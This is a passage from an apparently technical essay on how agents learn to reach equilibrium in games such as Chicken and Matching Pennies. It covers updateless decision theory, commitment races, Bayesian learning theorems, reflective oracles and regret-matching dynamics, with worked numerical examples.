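A player one level above her opponent has the advantage in Chicken. Suppose the second driver is at level 1 and makes the best response to whatever the first driver does. The first driver, at level 2, sees this and goes straight, so he swerves. If he moves up to level 2, he goes straight whenever he sees that she would yield. At level 3, she can choose to go straight whatever he does, so he swerves again. Diffractor suggests that people reach the next level naturally, for example when they resolve not to give in to threats so that nobody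 will have a reason to make them.

When the levels differ by one, each choice makes the next one possible, until both players have an action. This doesn't work when the levels are the same. A level 2 driver needs to see how her opponent reacts, but a level 2 opponent has no fixed way of reacting because he is waiting to see how she reacts.

Giving each driver a level 1 strategy as well doesn't solve the problem. Whichever driver applies a level 2 strategy to the other's level 1 strategy goes straight while the other swerves, and if both do so at once, they crash. Nor can each driver work out the other's level and go one higher, because two identical drivers would keep going higher forever. The framework describes a commitment race clearly but can't settle one between equals, because it requires one player to lead and the other to follow.

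Vanessa Kosoy's metathreat hierarchy, which Diffractor summarises, is an attempt to fix this by letting strategies randomise. At each level, the two players' strategies together define a Markov chain, a random process in which each step depends only on the one before. The chain moves among pairs of simpler strategies one level down. Under some technical conditions, it has a single stationary distribution, which gives the long-run frequency of each pair. The method draws a pair at random according to those frequencies, then repeats the process with that pair, moving down the levels until it reaches actions.

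Two players on the same level therefore have a defined outcome, and the method extends to more than two players. But their actions will generally be correlated, as if both could see the same random signal. Two drivers with such a signal are already in a much better position than strangers, as in the example of the referee's coin. Diffractor adds that little else is known about the hierarchy, so it isn't clear that players on the same level would do well under it.

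*My take on higher-order game theory*, a follow-up to Diffractor's essay, instead requires players on the same level to have accurate beliefs about each other. Two drivers who best-respond to such beliefs play a Nash equilibrium. Chicken has three Nash equilibria, and the method values a game for each player by that player's worst equilibrium, which is −1 for either driver. It leaves open how the players come to have accurate beliefs, which is what two updateless strangers most need to know.

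### How much to learn

Policy selection requires an agent to decide when to stop learning and choose a policy. One possible solution is for the agent to work this out for itself. In a comment on Demski's 2017 essay, Richard Ngo suggested adding another stage, in which the agent uses its very early beliefs to decide how to choose the policy with its slightly later beliefs. Martín Soto replied that each added stage better protects the agent from unwanted information, but puts an even less informed version of the agent in charge.

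Soto thinks no general method can remove this trade-off. An agent that chooses too early has too little information, but if it waits too long, it learns facts that it would have done better not to react to. It could avoid both mistakes only if it already knew which information to use, and that would require having thought at length or having started with the right prior by luck.

One reply is that information should never harm a well-designed updateless agent, so the agent has no reason to avoid it. The agent follows its policy whatever it learns, and if reacting to a fact would leave it worse off, the best policy is to act as if it hadn't learned that fact.

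This is correct as far as the agent's own prior goes, but the prior still has to determine which facts to react to. Suppose a driver gives probability *p* to the other being stubborn, meaning that he will go straight whatever her policy is. Otherwise, she thinks, he will predict her policy and make the best response to it. Then:

- a policy of always going straight earns −10 × *p* + 1 × (1 − *p*) = 1 − 11*p*
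- a policy of swerving when he goes straight earns −1, because he goes straight in either case

Always going straight is better if *p* is below 2/11, or about 18%. Suppose two updateless drivers each start with *p* at 10%. Even if they study each other in complete detail and discover that both are stubborn, they will still crash. Neither policy responds to the discovery, so the information neither helps nor harms them.

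A reader of Demski's 2019 essay argued that an agent could think for as long as it liked if it were willing to punish anyone who exploited this. Suppose a clever opponent expects the agent to give way, and so turns itself into a madman who never swerves. If the agent would crash into a madman with that history, the opponent has no reason to become one. Another reader answered that the agent would have to prove that its opponent won't swerve, yet not treat this as settled when choosing its own action. Nobody knows how to build an agent that does this in general. The second reader added that even if nobody could exploit an agent for thinking longer, the extra thought might make it so hard to predict that others couldn't cooperate with it.

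### Revising the prior

A fixed prior can cause trouble even when nobody is competing. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) describes a case in which Omega returns every week to ask for another $100 over the same coin toss. If the coin had landed the other way, Omega would have paid out $10,000 every week. An updateless agent that thinks the first payment worthwhile keeps paying forever because of what it would gain if the coin had landed the other way, even though it has long known that it didn't.

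The agent's designers also can't solve this simply by giving it a broad prior that covers many possible worlds. Agents need broad priors to learn, but some of those worlds will be very strange. Demski's example is a world of lizards who richly reward any agent whose policy is to update in the ordinary way. If the agent's prior gives that world a 50% chance, the agent may refuse to pay in Counterfactual Mugging on Earth because it is seeking a reward from lizards that don't exist.

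Demski considers a compromise called eventual learning. At each time, the agent chooses as an updateless agent would, but from a prior that already includes some of its older observations. Over time, the prior takes in every observation. The agent therefore still benefits from being updateless about recent events, but it eventually stops paying Omega for the old coin toss. Demski uses the proposal to show that an agent following standard UDT can refuse to learn, even though UDT's successes assume an agent that has somehow learned what problem it faces. Demski doesn't endorse eventual learning as a rule every rational agent must follow.

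The main objection is that any agent that updates has a reason to rewrite itself to stop updating. Demski replied that updateless agents might want to rewrite themselves too, especially if they could see that their priors were poor, and that nobody had proved otherwise. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) later sketched basic results on when several kinds of updateless agent would keep their properties over time.

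A prior can also leave out a possibility altogether. Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023), in *Open-minded updatelessness*, worry that a commitment race could push an early AI system into fixing its policy before it has thought of some important possibilities. A closed-minded updateless agent ignores any possibility it discovers later. An open-minded one works out what probability it should have given that possibility at the start, and follows the policy that looks best from the corrected prior.

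In their example, Alice plays Chicken against a driver who can predict her policy. He moves first, and she sees his move before choosing hers. At first she assumes he will make the best response to her policy, so she plans to go straight whatever he does. Then he goes straight, and it occurs to her that he might be the stubborn kind. An agent that updated on his move would conclude that he almost certainly is, and swerve. Alice instead asks how likely she should have thought this before the game began. With the payoffs used above, she swerves only if the answer is above 2/11. If it is 10%, she drives into him, because going straight is still the better policy under her corrected prior.

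If the answer is 25%, she swerves, and an ordinary opponent can exploit this. He knows that seeing him go straight will make her think of stubborn drivers, so he goes straight and gets +1. A closed-minded Alice would have beaten him, but she would have crashed into every stubborn driver. Under the corrected prior, the closed-minded policy would earn 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 10 = −1.75 on average, compared with −1 for swerving.

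Macé and colleagues show that no version of open-mindedness can always follow the policy that is best under the corrected prior and also always avoid this kind of exploitation. They prefer the version that follows the best policy, and accept that other agents will sometimes exploit it. But they recognise that an open-minded agent might have reasons to close its mind. A fixed policy may be easier for other agents to simulate, and therefore a more effective commitment. The pressure to commit early could therefore lead an agent to stop being open-minded before it has thought of the possibilities that would have changed its policy.

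## Bayesian learners reach equilibrium late, if at all

An updateless driver can keep crashing into a stubborn opponent however much she learns about him. Economists who model learning usually assume instead that a player starts with beliefs about the other player, revises them by Bayes' rule after each encounter, and always does what looks best given her current beliefs. If players like this reliably reach equilibrium, analysts could still use equilibrium to describe their later decisions, though not their first.

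### What Kalai and Lehrer proved

The best-known result of this kind concerns players who play the same game forever. Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, assumed that each player knows her own payoffs and sees what everyone does in each round. She doesn't need to know the other players' payoffs or believe they are rational. She has a belief about the strategies they are using for the whole repeated game, and she picks a strategy that maximises her expected payoff given that belief.

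The theorem also assumes absolute continuity, which means that each player's belief must give positive probability to any set of futures that has positive probability under the strategies the players actually use. The condition covers sets of infinite histories, so it isn't enough for a player to regard every finite sequence of moves as possible. Players can meet it simply by having a "grain of truth" in their beliefs, which means that each gives positive weight, however small, to the strategies the others are actually using.

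Under this condition, each player's predictions merge with actual play. *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (Nachbar 1996) defines a weak version of merging that covers only a limited number of future rounds. For any number of rounds and any margin of error, there is a date after which the player's probability for every sequence of moves over that many rounds is within that margin of the true probability. If her opponent randomises, she learns the probabilities of his moves but still can't predict each move.

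A grain of truth limits how often an opponent who doesn't randomise can surprise a player. Suppose she initially gives weight 1/1000 to his true strategy. The product of the probabilities she gave in advance to his actual moves can never fall below 1/1000, because she gave at least that much weight to a strategy that predicted all of them. Each time he makes a move she thought less than 50% likely, the product falls by more than half, so he can surprise her like this at most nine times, though the surprises can come arbitrarily late.

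Players who choose best responses to nearly correct predictions are close to equilibrium. Kalai and Lehrer conclude that play eventually comes close to an ε-Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player could gain more than ε by changing only her own. Play need not follow such an equilibrium exactly, but the two give nearly the same probabilities to the possible futures. For any positive ε and any permitted difference in probabilities, however small, there is, with probability 1, a date after which play stays that close.

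This resembles Demski's suggestion that an agent's decisions might be in approximate equilibrium only after some *n*. But the theorem sets no limit on how long play can take to reach approximate equilibrium. The time depends on the players' beliefs and on how play unfolds, and the players may not know when they have passed that point.

The conclusion also concerns only what the players do, and they can remain wrong about what would happen if they acted differently. Suppose two patient drivers swerve in every encounter because each believes that if they went straight even once, the other would go straight forever after. Both may be wrong and never find out. Nachbar explains that the proof handles such cases by constructing a different pair of strategies, in which each player really would respond as the other expects. That pair is an equilibrium with approximately the same path of play.

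### Two learners in Chicken

Suppose a driver meets the same opponent repeatedly. She is 99.9% sure that he goes straight at random 5% of the time, and gives a 0.1% chance that he always goes straight, which is what he actually does. With the payoffs above, going straight is her better choice as long as she thinks he has less than a 10% chance of going straight.

She first estimates a 5.1% chance that he will go straight, so she goes straight and they crash. Seeing him go straight multiplies the odds that he is stubborn by twenty, but those odds were so low that her estimate rises only to 6.9%. She goes straight again, and they crash again. Her estimate is now 32%, so she swerves from then on. Because her belief contained a grain of truth, she reaches an equilibrium, after two crashes in which she loses a total of 20.

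Now suppose both drivers learn this way from the same starting beliefs. They crash in the first two encounters, and both swerve in the third. Each has now seen the other swerve, so each rules out a stubborn opponent and becomes certain that the other goes straight one time in twenty. Both therefore go straight and crash in the fourth encounter and every later one, even though each updates correctly and always makes the best choice given her beliefs.

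This doesn't contradict the theorem, because neither driver's belief met its condition. Each went straight twice, swerved once and then went straight in every later round. Neither had considered that the other might follow such a pattern. Both thought any finite run of crashes was possible, but gave an endless run zero probability.

### The rounds that matter most

The theorem describes the long run, but players who discount the future get most of their value early. If each round has the same payoff and the discount factor is 0.9, the share of total value that falls in the first *n* rounds is

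1 − 0.9ⁿ

For *n* = 50 this is about 99.5%. If play comes close to equilibrium only after round 50, the theorem describes rounds that contain about half a percent of the value to the players. More patient players give the long run more weight. With a discount factor of 0.99, the first 50 rounds contain about 39% of the value, and it takes about 527 rounds to reach 99.5%. But a more patient player also has more reason to commit early, because she cares more about the later rounds in which the commitment will benefit her.

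Kalai and Lehrer's players choose from the same actions in every round, so their theorem doesn't cover a driver who locks her wheel permanently. Suppose the first driver does this in round 3, when 81% of the total value is still to come. The second driver soon learns that she will always go straight, so he swerves. His predictions are now accurate and his choices are best responses, but he has only learned to adapt to her commitment.

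If both players lock themselves into going straight in round 3, they crash in every round from then on. Each can predict the other perfectly, and each is making the best choice available because going straight is the only choice left. So players can predict accurately and play optimally from some round onward and still suffer a disaster they caused earlier.

### Strategies the opponent ruled out

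More open-minded beliefs would not guarantee that the two drivers who crash forever learn to predict each other, because no belief allows a player to learn to predict every possible strategy. Nachbar points out that for any method of forecasting an opponent's next move, there is a strategy that always plays the move that the method rates less likely. Against that strategy, the forecast probability is off by at least one half in every round. A player can therefore learn to predict only some strategies, and her opponent may be using one of the others.

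Nachbar's example uses Matching Pennies, in which each player shows one side of a coin. The first player wins if the sides match, and the second wins if they differ. In equilibrium, both show heads or tails with equal probability. Suppose each believes that the other either always shows heads, always shows tails, or tosses a fair coin every round, and gives each possibility some weight. Either player could learn to predict any of these three strategies.

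But a player who expects to learn also wants to use what she learns. One optimal plan for the first player is to show, from round 2 on, the side her opponent showed in round 1. The second player can plan to show the opposite of the side he saw in round 1. Neither plan is among the three strategies that the other player considered possible. If both follow these plans, the same player loses every round from round 2 on. The loser has seen the other player change sides once, and so concludes that the other is flipping a fair coin. No choice does better than any other against a fair coin, so the loser sees no reason to change.

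The difficulty is much more general than this example. Nachbar considers neutral sets of strategies, which are defined without using the payoffs to tailor them to an equilibrium. A neutral set treats the players alike, includes trivial variants of its members, and includes a deterministic version of any strategy that randomises. Nachbar's theorem covers games in which neither player has a strategy that is at least as good as every alternative whatever the other player does. If players are impatient enough, no belief lets a player both learn to predict every strategy in a neutral set and find a best response within it. In Matching Pennies and many other games, this is true however patient the players are.

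Adding more complicated strategies to the set doesn't help, because the best response then becomes more complicated too. Nachbar summarises the result in the version he published in 1997 by saying that each player chooses a strategy that the other was certain would not be played.

Nachbar (2003) explains the conflict more clearly in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*. For any strategy that a player might use, there is an "evil twin", a strategy for her opponent that would make her own strategy a mistake if she learned to predict it. In Chicken, the evil twin of an impatient driver's strategy does whatever she does. Whether they both swerve or both go straight, she would have done better to do the opposite, so she can't learn to predict him and still be choosing her best response. If she doesn't randomise, her strategy is its own evil twin, as it was for the two learners above, who made the same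 choice in every round.

The argument is weaker for patient drivers, who may both keep swerving for fear of provoking each other, even though either would do better in the current round by going straight.

Nachbar allows that players can both predict one another's play and optimise if their initial beliefs fit one another well enough, as they do in a Nash equilibrium, and doesn't claim that learning is likely to fail. But requiring both prediction and optimisation means that "substantial equilibration must occur before learning within the repeated game begins". A theory that relies on such initial beliefs still assumes part of the equilibrium that learning was supposed to explain.

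Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, argues that Nachbar asks for too much, because a player only needs to be able to predict the play that results when both players optimise, not every strategy in some broad set. In a coordination game, an evil twin also harms himself, so an optimising opponent has no reason to be one. Norman shows that learning can then succeed in such games. In one example, the players know that strategies depend on at most a fixed number of past rounds, and they start with uniform beliefs over all such strategies. Each can do nearly as well as possible with such a strategy, and play approaches an equilibrium.

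For impatient players in games like Matching Pennies, the conflict remains even under Norman's weaker requirement. Norman's proof doesn't cover Chicken, because a driver who goes straight does well when the other makes his best response. So some beliefs may allow drivers to learn successfully, but two drivers who start with the wrong beliefs can still crash forever.

### When someone must guess wrong

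In Nachbar's theorem, learning fails because of the players' initial beliefs. Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, found games in which it fails whatever the players initially believe.

In one version of Matching Pennies, the loser buys the winner a prize, such as an ice cream cone or a milkshake, that depends on which sides of their coins the players showed. Each player knows how much she values the prizes but not how much the other does. Equilibrium still requires both players to randomise, but a rational player does so only if she expects exactly the same payoff from either side of the coin.

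Suppose that after ten rounds, the second player predicts that the first will show heads with probability 12.7%. He is indifferent between showing heads and tails only if his values for the four outcomes satisfy one exact equation. Given his initial beliefs and ten rounds of history, he could have reached only finitely many predictions, but his values for the outcomes could lie anywhere in a continuous range. The chance that heads and tails are exactly equally good for him is therefore zero, so he shows one side for certain.

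The same reasoning applies to the first player. Like the robots Amma and Akua, the two players can't both predict each other, so at least one of them predicts badly in every round. To improve her prediction, a player has to act on what she has seen, and her action gives the other a reason to change what he does next.

This argument assumes that players care only about the current round. Foster and Young extended it to players who also care about future rounds, as long as they discount them at least slightly, and to any way of learning from observed actions. They start from a two-player game in which one player's gain is the other's loss and every equilibrium requires players to randomise over all their actions. They then shift the payoffs by small random amounts, drawn once before play begins. If the shifts are small enough, it is practically certain that at least one player never learns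 to predict the other and that play never comes close to a Nash equilibrium.

Chicken doesn't meet these conditions, because it has equilibria in which neither driver randomises. Drivers could learn to play one of those without being exactly indifferent between their options. But one driver would have to learn to yield before either has made a permanent commitment.

### A shared oracle

After these results, it was unclear whether any rich set of strategies could give Bayesian players a grain of truth. Small sets can, as in Kalai and Lehrer's example of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which every strategy cooperates until a fixed round or the first defection, and then defects forever. Whatever weights a player gives these strategies, one of them is a best response. In a richer set, players run into a regress. For example, a program that simulates its opponent before acting never finishes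 if its opponent does the same.

In *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016), Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein proposed using a reflective oracle, an idealised device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the oracle. Each query specifies a program, an action and a number *p*. The oracle answers yes if the probability that the program takes the action is above *p*, and no if it is below. If the probability is exactly *p*, the oracle may answer at random.

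The oracle's random answers prevent contradictions. For example, a program could ask the oracle whether the program is more likely than not to choose heads, then do the opposite of what the answer implies. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always choose tails, and if it always answered no, the program would always choose heads, so both answers would be false. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program chooses heads exactly half the time, and either answer is allowed.

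The set of strategies that programs can carry out with access to the oracle and a source of random numbers includes every strategy that an ordinary computer could follow. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) proved in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* that it also includes best responses to beliefs that spread their weight over the whole set. Each player can therefore give some weight to every strategy in the set, including those the other players choose. Leike notes in his thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), that such an agent has a grain of truth even if its environment contains other, equally powerful Bayesian agents.

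The 2016 paper concentrated on games that the players don't know. Wyeth and colleagues found that it hadn't fully stated or proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and they supplied one. In a known repeated game, Bayesian players who use this set eventually play approximately as in an ε-Nash equilibrium. In Matching Pennies, very impatient players come close to choosing each side half the time.

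This is possible because the set doesn't meet the conditions of the earlier impossibility results. Nachbar's result applies only if the set contains a deterministic version of every strategy that randomises, and some strategies here have none. Foster and Young's argument applies only when payoffs vary over a continuous range, but there are only as many programs as whole numbers. The oracle can also shift the players' beliefs enough to make two actions exactly equal in value, so that a rational player can randomise.

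However, all the players must consult the same oracle, and Wyeth and colleagues find this assumption hard to justify for people. In Chicken, the choice of oracle selects an equilibrium before the drivers meet, much as the referee's coin did. Suppose each driver asks the oracle whether the other will go straight more than one time in ten, and goes straight herself if the answer is no. The oracle can answer consistently in three ways, which correspond to the three equilibria of Chicken. It can answer yes to the first driver and no to the second, do the reverse, or randomize its answers so that each driver goes straight exactly one time in ten. If the drivers had different oracles, both could get the answer no and go straight.

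Wyeth and colleagues suggest, more speculatively, that a shared oracle might be a reasonable model for members of a common culture or for parts of a single mind. No real computer could contain a perfect oracle, but some reflective oracles are limit-computable, which means a program can produce a series of approximations that converge on the oracle's behaviour. The program can't compute how close its current approximation is, so players who relied on it wouldn't know when their predictions had become trustworthy.

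### Learning a game with permanent moves

Wyeth and colleagues also consider players who don't know the game's rules or the other players' strategies, and may not even know that other players exist. The game no longer has to repeat the same choices, so it can include permanent moves such as locking a steering wheel.

A player who best-responds to her beliefs isn't guaranteed to succeed here, because she may think experimenting is too dangerous. Ali's Planner fails to learn for a similar reason. The proof therefore uses players who follow Thompson sampling. Each player picks one hypothesis about her environment at random, with probabilities given by her current beliefs. She acts for a while as if it were true, then picks again using her updated beliefs. As time passes, the probability that each player's strategy is within ε of a best response approaches 1.

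But a best response here means the best a player can do given everything that has already happened. If both drivers have locked their wheels, each plays a best response in every later round because neither has any choices left.

Thompson sampling can even make such an outcome more likely, because the experiments that help players learn about an unknown game can include commitments that they can't undo. Suppose each driver thinks it 30% likely that the other will yield to a lock and 70% likely that he will go straight regardless. A driver who maximises her expected payoff won't lock, since locking would earn 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 10 = −6.7 per round. A driver who uses Thompson sampling acts as if the other will yield 30% of the time, and then she locks. If two such drivers choose independently in the first round, both lock in 9% of cases and crash in every round that follows.

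The same tools apply to a single agent that is uncertain about its own future choices. Wyeth and colleagues study an agent called Self-AIXI, which predicts how it will behave later and picks the action that looks best given that prediction, instead of planning ahead. Strotz's consistent planner also takes her later choices as given, but she foresees them correctly from the start, whereas Self-AIXI has to learn them. Wyeth and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI can have consistent beliefs about itself, because its own strategy is among those it considers. Earlier work suggested that it would eventually act optimally, but the argument depends on a further technical condition that nobody has shown to hold. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that predict both themselves and others, and treats each agent as part of the world it predicts.

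Kalai and Lehrer's theorem and the convergence theorems of Wyeth and colleagues don't establish how soon play will approach equilibrium, or limit what players can lose before then. Some simpler learning rules guarantee that a player's regret is small after a given number of rounds, but they don't generally lead to Nash equilibrium.

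## The equilibria that simple learning rules reach

A driver can learn without forming any belief about the other driver's strategy. She records past encounters and checks whether some fixed change to her own choices would have earned her more against the choices he actually made. The extra amount she would have earned is her regret. Simple rules can drive average regret toward zero at a known rate. But small regret only ensures that average play is close to certain equilibria weaker than Nash equilibrium.

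### Two ways to measure regret

Suppose a driver has met the same opponent *T* times. Write *a*ₜ for her action in round *t*, *c*ₜ for his, and *u*(*a*, *c*) for her payoff. Her external regret compares what she earned with what the best single action would have earned in every round:

max over *b* of (1/*T*) × Σ [*u*(*b*, *c*ₜ) − *u*(*a*ₜ, *c*ₜ)], summing over *t*

Swap regret allows finer changes. A swap rule φ gives a replacement for each action, such as swerving whenever she went straight and otherwise changing nothing. Her swap regret is what the best such rule would have gained her:

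max over φ of (1/*T*) × Σ [*u*(φ(*a*ₜ), *c*ₜ) − *u*(*a*ₜ, *c*ₜ)], summing over *t*

Suppose two drivers play Chicken for ten rounds and take turns going straight. Each earns +1 five times and −1 five times, for a total of 0. The first driver would have earned −5 by always swerving and 5 − 50 = −45 by always going straight. She couldn't have gained by swapping one action for the other either, since swerving in the rounds when she went straight would have lowered her total by 5, and going straight in the rounds when she swerved would have lowered it by 45. The same is true for the second driver, so neither has any regret.

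### From small regret to equilibrium

Let *P*(*a*, *c*) be the fraction of rounds in which she played *a* and he played *c*. The average gain from always playing *b* is then

Σ *P*(*a*, *c*) × [*u*(*b*, *c*) − *u*(*a*, *c*)], summing over *a* and *c*.

If this is zero or less for every player and every *b*, then *P* is a coarse correlated equilibrium, a joint distribution of play in which no player would gain by switching to one fixed action. If regret only shrinks toward zero, average play approaches the set of these equilibria.

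For swap regret, the sum runs over *c* alone and must be zero or less for each action *a* separately. With the signs reversed, this is Aumann's condition for a correlated equilibrium. Hart and Mas-Colell proved in *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* (2000) that average play approaches the set of correlated equilibria if and only if every player's swap regrets vanish.

Aumann's result requires rational players with a common prior, but here the players need only a record of past play to reach the same kind of equilibrium. Both have seen the same history, so it can coordinate their actions much as the referee's coin did.

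The two sets of equilibria are identical when each player has only two actions. If a driver had always swerved, only the rounds in which she went straight would have changed, so her gain from always swerving is the same as her gain from switching to swerve in those rounds.

Players can do badly and still have no regret. Suppose two drivers meet 19 times, crash once, and otherwise take turns going straight, nine times each. Each loses 10 in the crash and breaks even over the other 18 rounds. Either driver would also have lost 10 by always swerving, 1 for each of the ten times the other went straight. Neither therefore has any regret, yet each averages about −0.53 per round, compared with −0.1 in the mixed Nash equilibrium.

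The agents couldn't crash more often than this without regret. Suppose they crash with probability *x* and otherwise split evenly between the two pure equilibria. Each pure equilibrium must then be at least nine times as likely as a crash, so (1 − *x*)/2 ≥ 9*x*, which means *x* is at most 1/19.

People seem to avoid the worst of these outcomes. *Quasi-Conventions* (Skyrms 2023) describes an experiment by Duffy and Feltovich in which people played a version of Chicken and received recommended moves. They tended to follow recommendations that formed a good correlated equilibrium, but not those that formed a bad one. In a different coordination game, players who kept the same partner learned to ignore the recommendations and take turns.

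### Learning by matching regret

In 1997, Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra published a procedure that leads to correlated equilibria. Each player makes calibrated forecasts of the other's actions and plays a best response to them. When a driver's forecasts are calibrated, the other driver goes straight in, for example, about 30% of the rounds for which the forecast was 30%.

Hart and Mas-Colell found a simpler rule, called regret matching, that needs no forecasts. A player usually repeats her last action. For each alternative, she calculates how much more she would have earned on average if she had always played it in place of that action. If the gain is positive, she switches to the alternative with a probability proportional to the gain.

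Suppose two drivers who use this rule crash in their first encounter, and the probability of switching is the average gain divided by 30. Each would have gained 9 by swerving, so each has a 30% chance of swerving next time. The chance that they crash again is 49%.

Suppose that in the second round he swerves and she goes straight. He has no reason to regret swerving, so he keeps doing it. She still regrets the crash, but her average gain from swerving is now (9 − 1)/2 = 4, so her chance of switching falls to 13%. Each further round in which she goes straight unopposed reduces her total gain from swerving by 1. After nine unopposed rounds she has no regret left, and neither driver changes again. They have reached a pure Nash equilibrium, but chance determined which one.

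Players who switched every time they felt regret could get stuck. In Hart and Mas-Colell's example, two people want to choose the same option but start with different ones. If both always switch, they never choose the same one. The chance of repeating the last action breaks this cycle.

If every player uses regret matching, average play approaches the set of correlated equilibria with probability 1, though it need not settle on one of them. With a more complicated version, a player's regret approaches zero even if the others use different rules. The expected regret shrinks in proportion to 1/√*T*, where *T* is the number of rounds, so reducing it to a tenth takes about a hundred times as many rounds.

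Average regret can be low even after an early disaster. A crash in which swerving would have raised a driver's payoff by 9 adds only 9/*T* to her average regret over *T* rounds, or 0.01 after 900 rounds. Like Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, these guarantees don't cover drivers who have locked their wheels. Regret is also calculated with the other driver's past choices held fixed, so a driver who always swerves has no regret if the other always goes straight.

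### Agreeing to a lottery before the draw

With three or more actions, a distribution can satisfy the weaker condition and fail the stronger one. Skyrms uses a game studied by Georgalos, Ray and SenGupta:

| | Y | Z | X |
|---|---|---|---|
| **B** | 5, 2 | 0, 0 | 1, 4 |
| **C** | 0, 0 | 2, 5 | 1, 1 |
| **A** | 1, 1 | 4, 1 | 3, 3 |

The only Nash equilibrium is A with X, which gives each player 3. Suppose a fair coin instead chooses between B with Y and C with Z. Each player then expects 3.5, and neither could expect more than 2.5 by playing one fixed action while the other followed the coin. This coin flip is therefore a coarse correlated equilibrium.

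But when the coin selects C, the row player knows that the other player will play Z, so she would get 4 from A and only 2 from C. A is better for her than C whatever the other player does. The lottery works only if she has to decide whether to follow the coin before she learns the result.

Skyrms compares the two notions to a mediator and an arbitrator. A mediator makes a private recommendation, which each player can reject after hearing it. With an arbitrator, each player decides in advance whether to hand over the choice. In one of Skyrms's examples, drivers follow a traffic light that is sometimes yellow. A driver who sees yellow is supposed to proceed with caution, which earns 6, but would earn 7 by going at full speed because the other driver has a red light. Drivers who commit to obeying the light expect about 4.3, compared with 4 from always going.

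A driver who locks her steering wheel gains by forcing the other driver to adapt. In the coin lottery, both players have to bind themselves for both to benefit, and a player who bound herself alone would be worse off. If only the row player followed the coin, the other player could predict when she would play B and respond with X, and the row player would average 1.5.

Skyrms argues that coarse correlated equilibrium is too unstable to define a social convention, because a player who dislikes the lottery's result has a reason to break the agreement to follow it. Georgalos and colleagues tested such a lottery in an experiment where a computer would carry out the result for anyone who agreed in advance. A large majority of players chose for themselves instead and played the Nash equilibrium. Skyrms notes that the evidence is thin and that the Nash equilibrium in that experiment was unusually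 easy to find.

Some people might keep such agreements anyway. The philosopher Edward McClennen held that a rational person can choose a plan and stick to it even when her preferences change. Skyrms adds that software agents can do this because they carry out their programs.

Learners can also reach such a distribution without agreeing to anything. If two players alternate between B with Y and C with Z, neither has any external regret. But the row player would have gained 1 per round on average by playing A whenever they played C, and a rule that tracks only external regret does not measure that gain.

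### Average play can settle while actual play cycles

Average play can match an equilibrium even though the players never settle down. Suppose that in Matching Pennies, where the first player wins if the pennies match and the second wins if they differ, whoever loses a round switches sides for the next. Both start with heads, so the second player loses and switches to tails. The first then loses and switches to tails, the second switches back to heads, and finally the first does too. The cycle repeats every four rounds, so each player shows heads half the time, as in the equilibrium.

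Each combination of sides comes up a quarter of the time, as in the Nash equilibrium, and neither player has any regret. But a player who noticed the pattern could win every round. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022), by Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, lists results showing that averages can converge while round-by-round play diverges, repeats or is chaotic.

Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, gave a general reason why it is hard to make actual play converge. They call a learning process uncoupled if no player's adjustments depend on the other players' payoffs. Regret matching and most other simple rules are uncoupled. They proved that no smooth, deterministic uncoupled process that responds only to current strategies always converges to Nash equilibrium, even in games with only one equilibrium.

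One of their proofs uses a game with three players in a circle, each with two actions. Each player wants to choose a different action from the next player, and in the only equilibrium everyone chooses each action half the time. Suppose the second and third players do this, but the first chooses one action 51% of the time. A slight change to the third player's payoffs alone gives a second game in which 51% is the first player's equilibrium choice. The first player can't tell which game it is, so an uncoupled rule that stays still at equilibrium in the second game must also keep the first player at 51% in the original.

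No player corrects their own deviations while the others keep their strategies fixed, so corrections can only come from the players' reactions to one another. Hart and Mas-Colell show that these reactions can't cancel every small disturbance, so play can drift away from the equilibrium.

Reaching an equilibrium is harder than staying in one. Hart and Mas-Colell point out that an uncoupled learner may never reach equilibrium, even though it uses exactly the information that Aumann and Brandenburger's simplest result requires.

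Random search can get around the theorem. In *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (2006), Hart and Mas-Colell found that uncoupled players who experiment at random and remember the last two rounds can always reach a pure Nash equilibrium if the game has one. With three or more players, remembering only the last round isn't enough in general, but *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (2023) showed that it is enough in almost all games with a pure equilibrium when there are sufficiently many players.

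### Is there any rule that always reaches Nash equilibrium?

In *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023) dropped the requirement that players know only their own payoffs. They considered any deterministic rule that moves play continuously through the space of mixed strategies and stays put at every Nash equilibrium. They found a two-player game with three strategies per player in which no such rule converges to the equilibria.

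Their definition of convergence requires some quantity to fall steadily until play reaches equilibrium, and to be the same at all connected equilibria. In their game, the equilibria form a closed loop, while the space of all strategies has no holes. If play always converged to the loop, the whole space would have to shrink continuously onto it, which is impossible for the same reason that a drum skin can't shrink onto its rim without tearing.

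The game is degenerate, meaning that its payoffs coincide in a way that almost no games' payoffs do. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras point out in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (2026) that the theorem depends on both the game's degeneracy and the strict definition of convergence. In a nondegenerate game, players could move in a straight line toward one chosen equilibrium, but someone would have to find that equilibrium first, which is thought to be infeasible in large games.

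Biggar and colleagues conjecture that every rule guaranteed to reach Nash equilibrium has a similar flaw. They suggest that if each step of such a rule were feasible to compute, there would also be an efficient way to find Nash equilibria. They have proved this for two families of rules, but the general conjecture is still open.

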